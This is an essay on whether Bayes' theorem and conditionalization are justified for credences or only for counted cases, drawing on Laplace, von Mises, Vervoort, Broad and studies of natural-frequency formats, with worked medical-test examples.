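# Bayes' theorem: whether the axioms of conditional probability justify it, or only the counting of cases

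## The theorem, the product rule and the rule for changing beliefs

Bayes' theorem is a formula of probability theory. It connects the probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, with the probability of the evidence, given the hypothesis. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the formula is

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E, a *conditional probability*. The formula carries the name of Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the problem appeared in 1764, after his death. Doctors use it to interpret test results, and statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities from data. Bayesians, a large party among philosophers and statisticians, go further and put it at the centre of their account of how a reasonable person learns from experience.

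Nobody doubts the mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls a "mathematical triviality". People disagree about how useful the formula is when its probabilities measure belief. A probability can also be a share of cases. In the encyclopedia's example, 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January 2000. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died during the year. The probability that a randomly chosen American died that year, given that he or she was 75 or older, is therefore 1.36/16.6, or about 0.082, and anyone with the records can check it by counting.

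A probability can also be a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. A physicist may have a credence of 0.3 in a theory of matter. The theory is either true or false, and there is no population of universes in which to count how often it holds. One might therefore suspect that the formula is compelling only for counting, and that some other formula would work as well for beliefs. Bayesians reply with arguments from axioms, bets, the consistency of reasoning and the accuracy of beliefs, none of which involves counting cases.

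### From the axioms to the theorem

Take a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition such as "the patient has the disease" is true in some of them and false in the rest. A probability function P assigns a number to every proposition and satisfies three axioms:

1. P(A) is never below zero.
2. If A is true in every possibility, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

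For a finite list of possibilities, these conditions mean that each possibility has a weight of zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. It follows that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).

Conditional probability appears in none of the three axioms. It comes in with the *product rule*:

P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B)

Solving the product rule for the conditional probability gives the *ratio formula*, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is defined only when P(B) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts it as a definition, though other writers make it an axiom or try to derive it.

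Bayes' theorem is now two lines away. "H and E" is the same proposition as "E and H", so the product rule applies to it in both directions:

P(H and E) = P(H|E) × P(E)

P(H and E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

The two right-hand sides are equal, and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem. Because the theorem follows from the product rule, anyone who distrusts the theorem must distrust either that rule or some way people use the theorem.

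The denominator P(E) is often the hardest of the terms to judge directly, but one can build it from the others. E is true either together with H or without it, so the third axiom and the product rule give

P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

### A worked example

Before running a test, a doctor has a credence of 0.01 that a patient has a certain disease (H). Her credence that the result will be positive (E) is 0.8 on the assumption that the patient has the disease, and 0.1 on the assumption that the patient does not. Her *prior*, the credence she holds before seeing the evidence, is 0.01, and the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, is 0.8.

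These three numbers and the product rule determine her credence in each of the four possibilities. For example, her credence in the disease together with a positive result is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

| | Positive result (E) | Negative result (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (H) | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| No disease (not-H) | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Total | 0.107 | 0.893 | 1 |

So P(E) = 0.107, and P(H|E) = 0.008/0.107, or about 0.075. That is more than seven times the prior but still far too low for a diagnosis, because a false positive (0.099) is more than twelve times as probable as a true positive (0.008).

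The same answer is quicker to calculate using odds. The odds on the disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as probable with the disease as without it (0.8 against 0.1). Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 99, a probability of 8/107.

A doctor's numbers usually come from counts, and using them as credences requires an assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through a similar case: 2% of the women in a population have breast cancer, a test detects 95% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy women, and the credence after a positive result should be 0.16. Schwarz later points out that the probability axioms do not require anyone who knows the 2% figure to have a credence of 0.02 that this particular woman has cancer. Matching credences to known frequencies takes a further principle, which he calls probability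 coordination. Most Bayesians accept it, but it is an extra premise, and the doctor relies on it before she has seen any test result.

### Three claims under one name

The product rule and the theorem both concern credences that a person holds at a single time. The doctor's table is a snapshot: her P(H|E) of 0.075 is something she has already, before the test, while her credence in the disease is still 0.01. What she should believe once the result arrives is a separate matter, and Bayesians settle it with a further principle, the *rule of conditioning*, or conditionalization. On learning E and nothing more, make your new credence in H equal to your old P(H|E):

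P_new(H) = P_old(H|E)

The words "and nothing more" are needed because a person must condition on everything she learns. In an example of Schwarz's, a person dips litmus paper into a liquid. Her credence that the liquid is acidic, given that the paper turns red, is 0.9. If the paper turns red, her credence in acid should become 0.9, unless at the same moment she smells ammonium hydroxide, which she knows to be alkaline. She must then condition on the smell as well as the colour.

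It is easy to see why people run the theorem and the rule together. Replace P_old(H|E) by what the theorem makes it equal to, and the rule becomes

P_new(H) = P_old(E|H) × P_old(H) / P_old(E)

The rule differs from the theorem only on the left-hand side, where it replaces a conditional credence held now with an unconditional credence held later.

A doctor's credences can satisfy the theorem before and after a test even if she responds to the result unreasonably. Suppose she has seen a positive result and is certain of it. The two cells for a negative result fall to zero, and the two for a positive result must add up to 1. Let x be her new credence in "disease and positive result", which leaves 1 − x for "no disease and positive result". Her new P(H) and P(H|E) are both x, and her new P(E|H) and P(E) are both 1, so the theorem reduces to x = 1 × x / 1. This holds for any x above zero. She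 can move to 0.075, stay at 0.01 or jump to 0.9, and her credences will satisfy the axioms, the product rule and the theorem both before and after the test. The rule of conditioning gives 0.075 because it keeps the two remaining cells in their old proportion of 8 to 99.

In a 2009 post on the philosophy of science blog *It's Only a Theory*, *Does Bayes' Theorem Have Any Special Epistemological Significance?*, Gabriele could find nothing in the theorem beyond a constraint on credences at one time, which put it on a level with every other theorem of probability. A rule of learning requires two further assumptions, that the new credence in E is 1 and that the credence in H given E stays the same. Possibilities without E then have no weight, so the new credence in H equals the new credence in H given E, which by the second assumption equals the old credence in H given E.

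Most of the commenters agreed that the rule depends on these assumptions but disagreed about whether they are justified. One of them, Nathaniel, thought both were easy to justify. He argued that to believe E is just to give it probability 1, and that P(H|E) is how sure a person would be of H if she believed E, so consistency requires her to adopt that probability when she does come to believe E. Gabriele replied with an example in which a person thinks she sees a friend across the street, and then a well-informed acquaintance tells her the friend is out of town. She ought to become less sure, but if she has given a proposition credence 1, she can never lower it by conditioning. Nathaniel suggested taking the evidence to be "I thought I saw my friend" and giving the friend's presence a credence of 0.99 on that basis. This solves the problem, but somebody has to choose the 0.99 without help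 from the theorem.

Another commenter in the same discussion described a scientist who hears of a theory she has never considered. She has no prior for it to update, so her first credence in it must come from somewhere other than the rule.

The theorem is mostly an aid to calculation. P(H|E) is often hard to judge directly, but the hypothesis itself may determine P(E|H). One of the blog's commenters imagined a person with a credence of 0.3 in quantum mechanics and 0.5 in the decay of a certain particle, where quantum mechanics gives the decay a chance of 0.9. By the theorem, the person's credence in quantum mechanics given the decay is 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.54. The theorem also has a social advantage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts the data, and the theorem then lets them trace their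 disagreement to their priors.

The LessWrong post *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference* notes that "Bayes' theorem itself isn't Bayesian." Statisticians who refuse to speak of the probability of a hypothesis still use the theorem whenever the quantities in it are frequencies.

### The dispute

The mathematics leaves open why a person's credences should obey the product rule and why she should follow the rule of conditioning when she learns something.

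A person can accept the product rule for her credences at every moment and still reject conditioning as a universal rule for changing them. The philosopher Stephen Yablo takes a position close to this in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026). He objects to the assumption that credences conditional on E stay fixed when one learns E. He argues that learning that E is true sometimes also changes our view of which facts make it true, and that a different update is then preferable. He offers a generalization of the Bayesian rule to cover these cases. So specialists still dispute the second of Gabriele's assumptions.

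In less specialized debate the two questions tend to merge. On LessWrong, an online forum devoted to reasoning, one commenter illustrated conditional probability with a fair die. The probability of a four is 1/6, and given that the number is even it is 1/3. The commenter took the ratio formula to be true by definition, rearranged it and concluded that Bayes' theorem is logically necessary. The algebra is correct, but a definition only settles how people will use a symbol. If P(A|B) is shorthand for a ratio, the ratio formula is true, but nobody has to hold any particular belief because of it. A definition cannot settle whether a person's confidence in A on the supposition that B should equal that ratio, which is the question if P(A|B) stands for that confidence.

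A commenter in another LessWrong thread, under lukeprog's essay *How to Fix Science*, made this objection. The commenter argued that Bayesian inference is a method, and no method follows from mathematical axioms alone. The axioms don't apply to the world until someone interprets the word "probability", which has several possible meanings. We may have good reason to think the axioms are true of frequencies, but it "doesn't automatically follow" that they are true of degrees of belief. In a postscript, the commenter wrote that the ratio formula is usually a definition, so Bayesians add the rule of conditioning to connect it to real beliefs, and that rule is what needs justifying.

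In reply, one reader appealed to Cox's theorem, in which the physicist Richard Cox derives the rules of probability from a few general conditions on reasoning under uncertainty. He added that frequencies are the ones that need delicate handling, because they involve infinite limits and experiments that nobody can repeat forever. Another reader conceded that Cox's theorem may itself assume the rule of conditioning, and thought a betting argument was the easier way to reach that rule.

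The LessWrong post *Am I Understanding Bayes Right?* also moves from cases to credences. The learner who wrote it pictures evidence as ruling out possible worlds, and writes that whoever accepts this picture must accept the theorem. The picture makes the formula obvious, but the learner is puzzled by the habit of describing probability as how certain one is of a belief.

One can build these worries into an argument against the Bayesian use of the formula:

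1. When probabilities are shares of counted cases, the product rule is plain arithmetic, and Bayes' theorem with it.
2. Credences are not shares of counted cases.
3. Nothing except counting supports the product rule, or the rule of conditioning that builds on it.
4. Therefore, when probabilities are credences, nothing favours this way of changing them over any other.

The commenter under *How to Fix Science* comes close to the first two premises but goes no further. He calls Bayesian inference a valuable method with "some sort of justification", which is hard to reconcile with premise 3, and he never suggests that rival rules are equally good. The full argument extends his doubt as a sceptic might. It needs premise 3 because, even if counting cases fails to support a rule for credences, something else might support it.

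Bayesians direct their answers at that premise. In the comments on *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, a long critique of their programme by the blogger nostalgebraist (2017), a defender quoted a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. "We didn't choose that formalism arbitrarily!" says the Bayesian character, who cites a family of theorems. Each purports to show that a person whose conduct does not fit probability theory is following a dominated strategy, one that some alternative beats in at least one case and matches in all the others. The blogger was sceptical of some of these results, and also had the more practical complaint that the theorems assume a person who has the relevant hypotheses laid out before her, with all their logical connections, which nobody has in most real decisions. That complaint limits where the rule applies, but leaves open whether anything else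 would be as good where it does apply, as in the case of the doctor and her test.

Premise 1 is also limited. Counting patients can establish that 8 in every 107 who test positive have the disease, but this is a proportion within a group at one moment, and it was true before this patient took the test. To conclude that the doctor's credence should *become* 8/107 when she sees the result, one has to add that she should now judge the patient as a member of that group. A person who trusts only counting needs a reason for that step just as much as the Bayesian does.

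## Conditional probability as a share of counted cases

Multiplying every entry in the doctor's table by 1,000 turns it into a count of 1,000 imagined people in her patient's position. Ten of them have the disease and 990 do not. The test is positive for 8 of the 10 and 99 of the 990, so 107 people test positive.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 8 | 2 | 10 |
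| No disease | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Let P(A) now mean the share of the whole group who have feature A, and let P(A|B) mean the share of the people with feature B who also have A. Of the 107 people with a positive result, 8 are ill. Those 107 make up 107/1,000 of the group. Multiplying the two shares gives

(8/107) × (107/1,000) = 8/1,000

which is the share of the group who are both ill and positive. The 107 cancels, and any other number would have cancelled too. If n(B) is the number of people with B in a group of N, then

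[n(A and B) / n(B)] × [n(B) / N] = n(A and B) / N

so long as at least one person has B. This is the product rule, and it holds for every finite group and every pair of features. A real group of 1,000 might contain 11 true positives and 94 false ones, and the rule would fit those figures just as exactly.

Each of the three shares has its own meaning. One can find the proportion of ill people among the positives by going through 107 files, without knowing how many people took the test. The product rule therefore relates quantities that can be found separately, so it is more than a convention about the symbol P(A|B). It follows from the counts by arithmetic, and anyone who accepts the counts must also accept the rule. Bayes' theorem relates two ways of describing the same eight people, as 8/107 of those who test positive or as 8/10 of those who are ill. Experiments suggest that people also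 find the theorem easier to use when it is expressed in counts.

How far this certainty extends depends on what one is counting, and the advocates of counting have counted different things.

### Possible outcomes, actual people and endless sequences

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that the cases are equally possible. A conditional probability is the same ratio among the cases that remain possible after some event has happened. In his example, there are three urns, A, B and C. Two hold only white balls and one holds only black balls, but nobody knows which. A ball drawn from C is white in two of the three cases. After a white ball is drawn from C, the black balls must be in A or B, so the probability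 of drawing white from B is 1/2. The probability of drawing white from both B and C is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, which matches the one case in three where the black balls are in A. Laplace states the product rule, derives the ratio formula from it, and goes on to the rule for reasoning from events back to their causes, which is Bayes' theorem.

Laplace's cases are possibilities that a person cannot rule out, and only one of the three arrangements of the urns is real. *A Philosophical Essay* explains equally possible cases as those we are "equally undecided about", so the theory refers to a state of mind from the start.

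By contrast, we can count all of the thousand people. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran gives the example of a World Health Organization report that non-communicable diseases caused 68% of deaths worldwide in 2012. On the actual-frequency interpretation, the probability that a person who died in 2012 died of such a disease is therefore 0.68. A and B in P(B|A) can be any two descriptions, as long as we can count the things they apply to.

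The philosopher Easwaran argues that on this interpretation every probability is essentially conditional. Heart attacks have one frequency among American men in their forties, another among all Americans, and another among all human beings, but they have no frequency independent of any group. A frequency needs a denominator, which comes from choosing a group, called the *reference class*. Conditioning narrows that group. The frequency of heart attacks among American men in their forties, given that they smoke, is the frequency among those who smoke. In the medical example, even the "unconditional" 107/1,000 is the share of positive results given membership of the thousand.

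Easwaran thinks that this is clearly true only of actual frequencies. Many statisticians instead mean the frequency that would emerge if someone repeated an experiment many times. Suppose an urn holds 3 white and 7 black balls, and someone draws two without replacement. The probability that the second ball is black is 7/10, and given that the first is white it is 7/9. The colour of the first ball is a condition because it varies between repetitions. Easwaran treats the contents of the urn as background, since the experimental set-up stays fixed. The difference matters when one reverses a conditional probability, as Bayes' theorem does. The probability that the first ball was white, given that the second is black, is 1/3. But the probability that the urn holds 3 white and 7 black balls, given that the second is black, has no meaning for this kind of frequentist unless someone also picks the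 urn at random. On this view, a hypothesis is true or false and is not the outcome of a repeatable experiment, so it has no probability and nobody can condition on it.

Easwaran is less definite about probabilities that measure how strongly one proposition supports another. These also seem to need a proposition on each side of the bar, but the one on the right may be a tautology, and one could then call the result unconditional.

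The mathematician Richard von Mises gave the theory of repeated experiments its best-known form. His 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* starts from what he calls a kollektiv, an infinite sequence of observations in which the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit. He defines the result's probability as that limit. He answers the objection that every real sequence is finite by saying that every real straight line is finite too, and geometry still does well with infinite ones.

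A conditional probability, on this theory, is a limiting frequency in a shortened sequence. Imagine a clinic that tests patients without end and records, for each, whether the result is positive (E) and whether the patient is ill (H). After n patients the share of positives is n(E)/n, and the share who are both ill and positive is n(H and E)/n. Suppose these approach 0.107 and 0.008. Now strike out every patient with a negative result. Among those who remain, the frequency of illness is n(H and E)/n(E), which one can also write as

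[n(H and E)/n] / [n(E)/n]

As n grows, this approaches 0.008/0.107. The arithmetic for the thousand people holds at every finite stage and also in the limit, provided the limit of n(E)/n is above zero. Von Mises calls the operation *partitioning* and derives Bayes' theorem from it.

Partitioning differs from what von Mises calls *place selection*, another way of shortening a sequence. Place selection keeps or drops each observation based only on its position and earlier results, for instance by keeping every patient who comes directly after one with a positive result. Von Mises's condition of randomness requires that no place selection change the limiting frequencies, and he supports it with the failure of all gambling systems. Selecting patients by the previous patient's result therefore leaves the probability of illness at 0.01, whereas partitioning by each patient's own result changes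 it to 0.075.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) reviewed von Mises's book on probability in the journal *Mind*, under *Critical Notices*. He found it "rather futile" to offer partitioning as a fundamental operation, because its rule follows from the multiplication rule. He is right about the algebra, but partitioning also gives a frequentist an account of what a conditional probability is, which the algebra does not.

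Von Mises accepted Bayes' theorem, and in his lecture he complained of the "inconceivably aggressive attitude" that some statisticians took towards it. If someone repeatedly picks an urn at random from a stock of different urns and draws from it, the prior is a frequency like any other, and the theorem gives a complete answer. If nobody knows how often each urn comes up, the theorem cannot give a complete answer, although the prior matters less as the number of draws grows.

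### Vervoort's revival of the frequency theory

The philosopher Louis Vervoort has revived this approach in a simpler form in *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026). He holds that a probability exists only where one can repeat an experiment under the same conditions and the frequencies of its results settle down as the trials accumulate. The probability of a result is the value at which its frequency settles, within a stated margin of error, so the definition needs no infinite sequence. Vervoort also drops the separate condition of randomness. On his account, Laplace's ratio remains a convenient formula for dice, cards and other objects designed to give equally frequent outcomes.

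Because changing the conditions can change the frequencies, Vervoort suggests writing P(R|C) for the probability of result R under conditions C, and calls conditional probability the basic notion. Easwaran would object to the vertical bar because C is an experimental set-up. Vervoort partly concedes the point by warning that C must stay constant through all the trials. If C never varies, the experiment gives no frequency for C that could be used to invert P(R|C) into P(C|R).

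Vervoort's most ambitious claim is that the frequency theory can absorb the Bayesianism of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who assigned probabilities to hypotheses based on a person's information. Vervoort takes an example from Jaynes's textbook. Eleven machines each fill a box with widgets. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh, the bad machine, makes one in three. Someone picks a box at random, then a widget from it, and the widget is defective. The problem is to find the probability that the box came from the bad machine.

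A quick way to find the answer is to count the defective widgets among six typical widgets from each box. The ten good boxes contribute one defective widget each and the bad box contributes two. Of these 12 defective widgets, 2 come from the bad box, so the probability is 1/6. Jaynes would call this the probability of a hypothesis given the data. Vervoort has a robot repeatedly pick boxes and widgets, and reads 1/6 as the share of defective picks that came from the bad box. He treats what Jaynes calls prior information as a description of the experiment.

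The translation works because the example already includes picking a box at random. Vervoort reports that it worked in every example he examined, but he made no systematic survey, and he only conjectures that it extends to all coherent subjective theories. He holds that there is no probability where no repeatable experiment is available, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that a dictator will start a world war. He also quotes Jaynes's admission that there is "little hope" of using Bayes' theorem to put numbers on the standing of Newton's theory.

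The unification is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Vervoort has shown that Bayesians and frequentists agree about widgets, but there was little doubt that they did. They disagree about things like a credence of 0.3 in quantum mechanics, which the frequency theory excludes rather than translates. Vervoort's better argument is that frequencies obey the axioms of probability automatically, while defenders of most other interpretations must explain why their probabilities should, but this only explains why frequencies obey the axioms.

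### Whether the cases weigh the same

When we count people, it is natural to give each person the same weight, but giving possible outcomes the same weight takes a judgement, as Laplace knew. He discusses a game in which a player tosses a coin up to twice and wins if heads comes up. Two throws have four equally possible results, and three of them include at least one head, so the probability of winning is 3/4. The mathematician d'Alembert reasoned that the player stops after a head on the first throw, which leaves three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice) and a probability of 2/3. Laplace replies that these three cases are not equally possible. Heads at once covers two of the original four results, so it has probability 1/2, and the other cases have 1/4 each.

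Laplace is open to a similar challenge a few pages later. An urn holds two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again, getting white both times. Laplace considers two hypotheses, that only one ball is white or that both are, and gives them equal initial weight. Two white draws have probability 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the hypotheses' probabilities become 1/5 and 4/5, and a third white draw has probability 9/10. But if one lists the colours ball by ball, "one white and one black" can occur in two ways and "both white" in only one. With those weights, the hypotheses' probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, and a third white draw has probability 5/6. Both calculations follow the product rule, but they treat different cases as equally likely. Counting cannot settle which cases to treat that way, because that choice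 has to be made before the counting starts.

Counting possible worlds, as *Am I Understanding Bayes Right?* does, raises the same problem. The learner who wrote the post imagines looking into a garage and seeing no dragon, which eliminates the worlds with a visible one. Suppose there were three worlds, one with no dragon, one with a visible dragon and one with an invisible dragon. The look raises the probability of "no dragon" from 1/3 to 1/2. If the invisible dragon could be any of ten sizes, each counted as a separate world, the probability rises from 1/12 to 1/11 instead.

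Vervoort discusses a geometrical case of this kind, Bertrand's paradox. One draws a chord of a circle at random and asks how likely it is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer can be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the procedure for drawing the chord. Vervoort concludes that the question is incomplete without a specified procedure. That is a good answer for a physical experiment, but it doesn't help someone who has to form an opinion without knowing the procedure.

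Von Mises argued that "equally possible" can only mean "equally likely", and Broad agreed that this makes Laplace's definition of probability circular, unless one accepts equal probability as a notion that needs no definition. Even then, one has to divide unequal cases into equal ones before counting them. Broad discusses a loaded die whose faces 1 to 6 come up with frequencies of 1/21, 2/21 and so on, up to 6/21. A follower of Laplace can divide each face into as many cases as its number, which makes 21 equal cases. Nine of these belong to odd faces, and five of the nine belong to face 5, so the probability of a five given an odd number is 5/9, rather than the 1/3 that counting faces would give.

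The 21 cases give the right number, 5/9, but they don't correspond to anything in the die. We choose how many cases to use by looking at the frequencies, which is why von Mises found the procedure artificial. Also, no finite number of equal cases can exactly reproduce a weight such as 1/√2. Von Mises saw no reason to regard equal probabilities as more basic than unequal ones, because we learn about both from experience. The faces of a fair die have different numbers of spots, and we know only from experience that the spots make no difference. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he writes that the theory of probability only derives new distributions from initial ones.

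Weight is therefore more basic than number, and this affects the sceptic's argument. The 107 cancels in the product rule because the parts of the group add up to the whole. It would cancel equally well if the table recorded kilograms of ore. The rule holds for shares of any additive quantity, whether or not it comes in units one can count. Credences that satisfy the axioms are also additive, so the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) is the share of the credence in B that falls on A. Whether confidence in A on the supposition of B should equal that share remains open. Kevin Van Horn's theorem, which derives ratios of cases from conditions on reasoning, is one attempt to settle the question.

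A further assumption is that the cases left after the evidence keep their relative probabilities. The blog post *The Pro Rata Rule and Mellor's Justification of Bayesian Conditionalization* presents an argument for this by the philosopher D. H. Mellor, using an ordinary die whose faces each have probability 1/6. If one learns that the result is odd, the faces 1, 3 and 5 cannot keep their old probabilities, because these add up to only 1/2. Mellor's *pro rata* rule divides each by 1/2, which raises it to 1/3 and preserves the proportions between them, as conditioning requires.

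The rule is attractive, but as with the doctor's table, the need for a total of 1 does not establish it, since 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 also add up to 1. The post's reason for choosing equal thirds is the intuition that new probabilities should preserve the relative values of the old ones, which comes close to assuming the rule of conditioning. Giving each of the three remaining faces a third assumes that they are still equally probable. In the Monty Hall game, for example, the remaining cases are no longer equally probable, because the way the player gets the evidence favours some of them over others.

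The example of the thousand people seems to avoid this difficulty, because a person who tests positive still counts as one person afterwards. It avoids the difficulty because learning the test results does nothing to the people. Opening an envelope changes the doctor's opinion about one patient, but eight of the 107 people who tested positive are ill both before and after.

### From a share of the group to one patient

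The doctor knows that 8 in 107 of those who test positive are ill, and that her patient has tested positive. To reach a credence of 8/107 that the patient is ill, she also needs a principle like Schwarz's probability coordination. Under this principle, if you know that a person belongs to a group and what share of the group has some feature, and you know nothing else relevant, your credence that the person has the feature should equal that share. Philosophers call this step from a share to a credence *direct inference*.

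Counting cases does not establish this principle. Suppose someone agrees that 8 of the 107 are ill and still has a credence of 0.9 that this patient is ill. She has made no mistake about the group, and the figures are consistent with the patient being either ill or well. Her credence may well be unreasonable, but showing this requires a premise about what people ought to believe.

Before the test, the doctor knows only that her patient belongs to the thousand, so by the matching principle her credence should be 10/1,000. Afterwards she knows that the patient belongs to the 107, so it should be 8/107. By applying the matching principle twice, she has moved from a prior to a posterior exactly as the rule of conditioning prescribes. Someone who trusts counts therefore needs no separate rule for changing beliefs where the relevant shares are available. But the doctor still needs a reason to switch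 groups, because her patient still belongs to the thousand.

The usual advice is to prefer the narrower group. In an example from the philosopher Wallmann, a broad statistic supports a credence of 0.273 that a man called Roland smokes. Once we learn that he is 32 and that 35.7% of Austrian men of that age smoke, the credence should become 0.357. Wallmann says this credence is a rational degree of belief, not a physical property of Roland. Thorn remarks in *On the preference for more specific reference classes* that writers usually take this preference for granted and have made little effort to explain it. Thorn's own defence compares the credences that different policies would produce, so it goes beyond counting.

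Following the advice to the extreme defeats its purpose. Von Mises gave the example of a Mr Smith who has just turned 40 and wonders whether he will reach 41. He is an Englishman, and there are statistics for Englishmen, but Broad adds that he may also be a Yorkshireman, an Etonian and a Plymouth Brother. With enough such details, he becomes the only known member of his class, and a limiting frequency no longer makes sense. One has to stop at the narrowest group for which good figures exist, or leave out details that make no difference. But Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities.

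Von Mises took the Mr Smith case to show that talk of one man's probability is meaningless. Broad thought it showed only that such a probability is always relative to certain data. In his view, we can measure the probability of Mr Smith's survival, relative only to the information that he is an Englishman of 40, by the frequency of survival among such men. I take this to be the matching principle again, and Broad gives no frequency that would support it.

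Frequencies might supply the missing support through *calibration*. A person is well calibrated if, for each credence she holds, the share of propositions that are true matches that credence, so that three in ten of those she believes to degree 0.3 are true. *Calibration* (van Fraassen, 1983) uses this idea to propose a frequency justification for personal probability. In the medical example, a doctor is calibrated if he gives a credence of 8/107 to illness in each of the 107 people who test positive and 2/893 in each of the 893 who test negative. But a colleague who ignores the test and gives all thousand people a credence of 0.01 is also calibrated, since ten of them are ill. Calibration rules out a credence of 0.9 for everyone who tests positive, but it does not require anyone to respond to the test result. To prefer the first doctor, one must also value distinguishing the ill from the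 well.

Broad raised another difficulty, which arises even for someone with no interest in individual patients. The proportion of sixes in a die's throws so far is logically compatible with any limit that the proportion might approach in an infinite series. Broad concluded that any reason to believe in one limit over another must rest on principles of probability in some other sense of the word. He did not regard this as a refutation of von Mises's definition, but his conclusion means that a person who wants to learn the frequencies from experience must first form reasonable beliefs about them.

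### The frequentist reply

A frequentist can answer that the theory was never meant to do any of this. Von Mises refused to apply the mathematics to the question whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that is an isolated fact, not one of a series of repeated observations. People do call such things "probable", but he pointed out that they also use the word "energy" in ways unrelated to physics, and physicists do not change their definition to suit them. Vervoort allows that one might attach a subjective "likelihood" to an unrepeatable event, but holds that there is no scientific probability without a possible experiment.

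The reply is consistent, and it answers the complaint that the frequency theory lacks a matching principle, because a theory that has no rules for credences doesn't need one. But a theory that has no rules for one-off credences also gives the sceptic no grounds for thinking that every way of changing them is equally good.

Frequentists can still offer the doctor some practical guidance, because a clinic's policy is repeatable. If the clinic treats everyone who tests positive, about 8 in every 107 treatments will go to people who are ill, and the managers can weigh the benefit to those 8 against the harm to the other 99. An insurance company needs no more information than this. The patient, however, will have the treatment once. If she asks how confident she should be that she is ill, a frequentist can tell her the share and the group it comes from, but not how confident to be in her own case.

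## Why the theorem is easier to grasp in counts

People solve problems like the doctor's more often when the figures are given as counts of patients than as probabilities. A sceptic could take this as a sign that Bayes' theorem is really about counting, and that it applies to beliefs only because it holds for counts. Whether that follows depends on why counts help. If they only shorten the arithmetic, we can infer little from their advantage about where the theorem applies.

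### One problem in two formats

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew the theorem. Each student worked through 15 problems twice, in different formats. In one problem, a woman of forty has a positive mammogram (an X-ray test for breast cancer) at a routine screening. Two of the four formats compare as follows:

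| | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1% | 10 out of every 1,000 women |
| Positive result, with cancer | 80% | 8 out of every 10 |
| Positive result, without cancer | 9.6% | 95 out of every 990 |
| Question | How probable is cancer, for a woman with a positive result? | How many women in a new sample with positive results have cancer? |
| Answer | 7.8% | 8 out of 103 |
| Correct solutions, all 15 problems | 16% | 46% |

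A solution counted as correct only if the student reached the right number, to within rounding, and her written notes showed a valid method. With probabilities, the correct solutions (69) barely outnumbered the answers that simply repeated the likelihood (67), which is 80% in this problem. Doctors made the same mistake in an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, where 95 of 100 put the probability of cancer between 70% and 80%.

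Counts require less calculation. With probabilities, a student has to calculate (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), but with counts she needs only 8 / (8 + 95). She can ignore the 1% rate of cancer because the number 8 already reflects it.

Another pair of formats tested the ratio formula almost directly. Students learned only that a woman has a 10.3% probability of a positive result and a 0.8% probability of both cancer and a positive result, so they just had to divide the second number by the first. The formula was not obvious to most of them: 28% of solutions were correct, and another 22% gave the probability of both cancer and a positive result. When the same figures came as 103 and 8 out of every 1,000 women, 50% of solutions were correct.

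In a second study, with 15 students at the University of Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage stated half of the problems in percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer", and half in probabilities for one person. The students solved 11% of the problems with group percentages and 12% of the others. This result is awkward for the sceptic because a percentage of women is a share of counted cases, which is what the counting interpretation takes a probability to be, yet the percentages did not help the students. They needed whole numbers that kept track of the size of each subgroup. However, every question asked about a single case, and the evidence would be stronger if the questions had varied too.

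### How large the advantage is

*Natural frequencies* are counts that come from dividing up a single group, so that the 8 women are among the 10, and the 10 among the 1,000. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research on them, and the full meta-analysis appeared in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis found 24% of people solve such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so counts help, but about three quarters of people still fail.

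Success also depends on who takes part. *Base-rate respect*, a 2007 review by the psychologists Barbey and Sloman, collects results for problems stated in counts, ranging from 31% to 72% correct. It cites evidence that paid participants from selective universities do best. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a survey of 342 students, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

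These figures measure how often people find the answer unaided. A person might fail to find it and still be fully convinced when someone shows her the 103 women and points to the 8. The experiments did not test whether people were convinced in this way, which is closer to what people mean when they say that counting makes the theorem compelling.

### Observed frequencies or visible subsets

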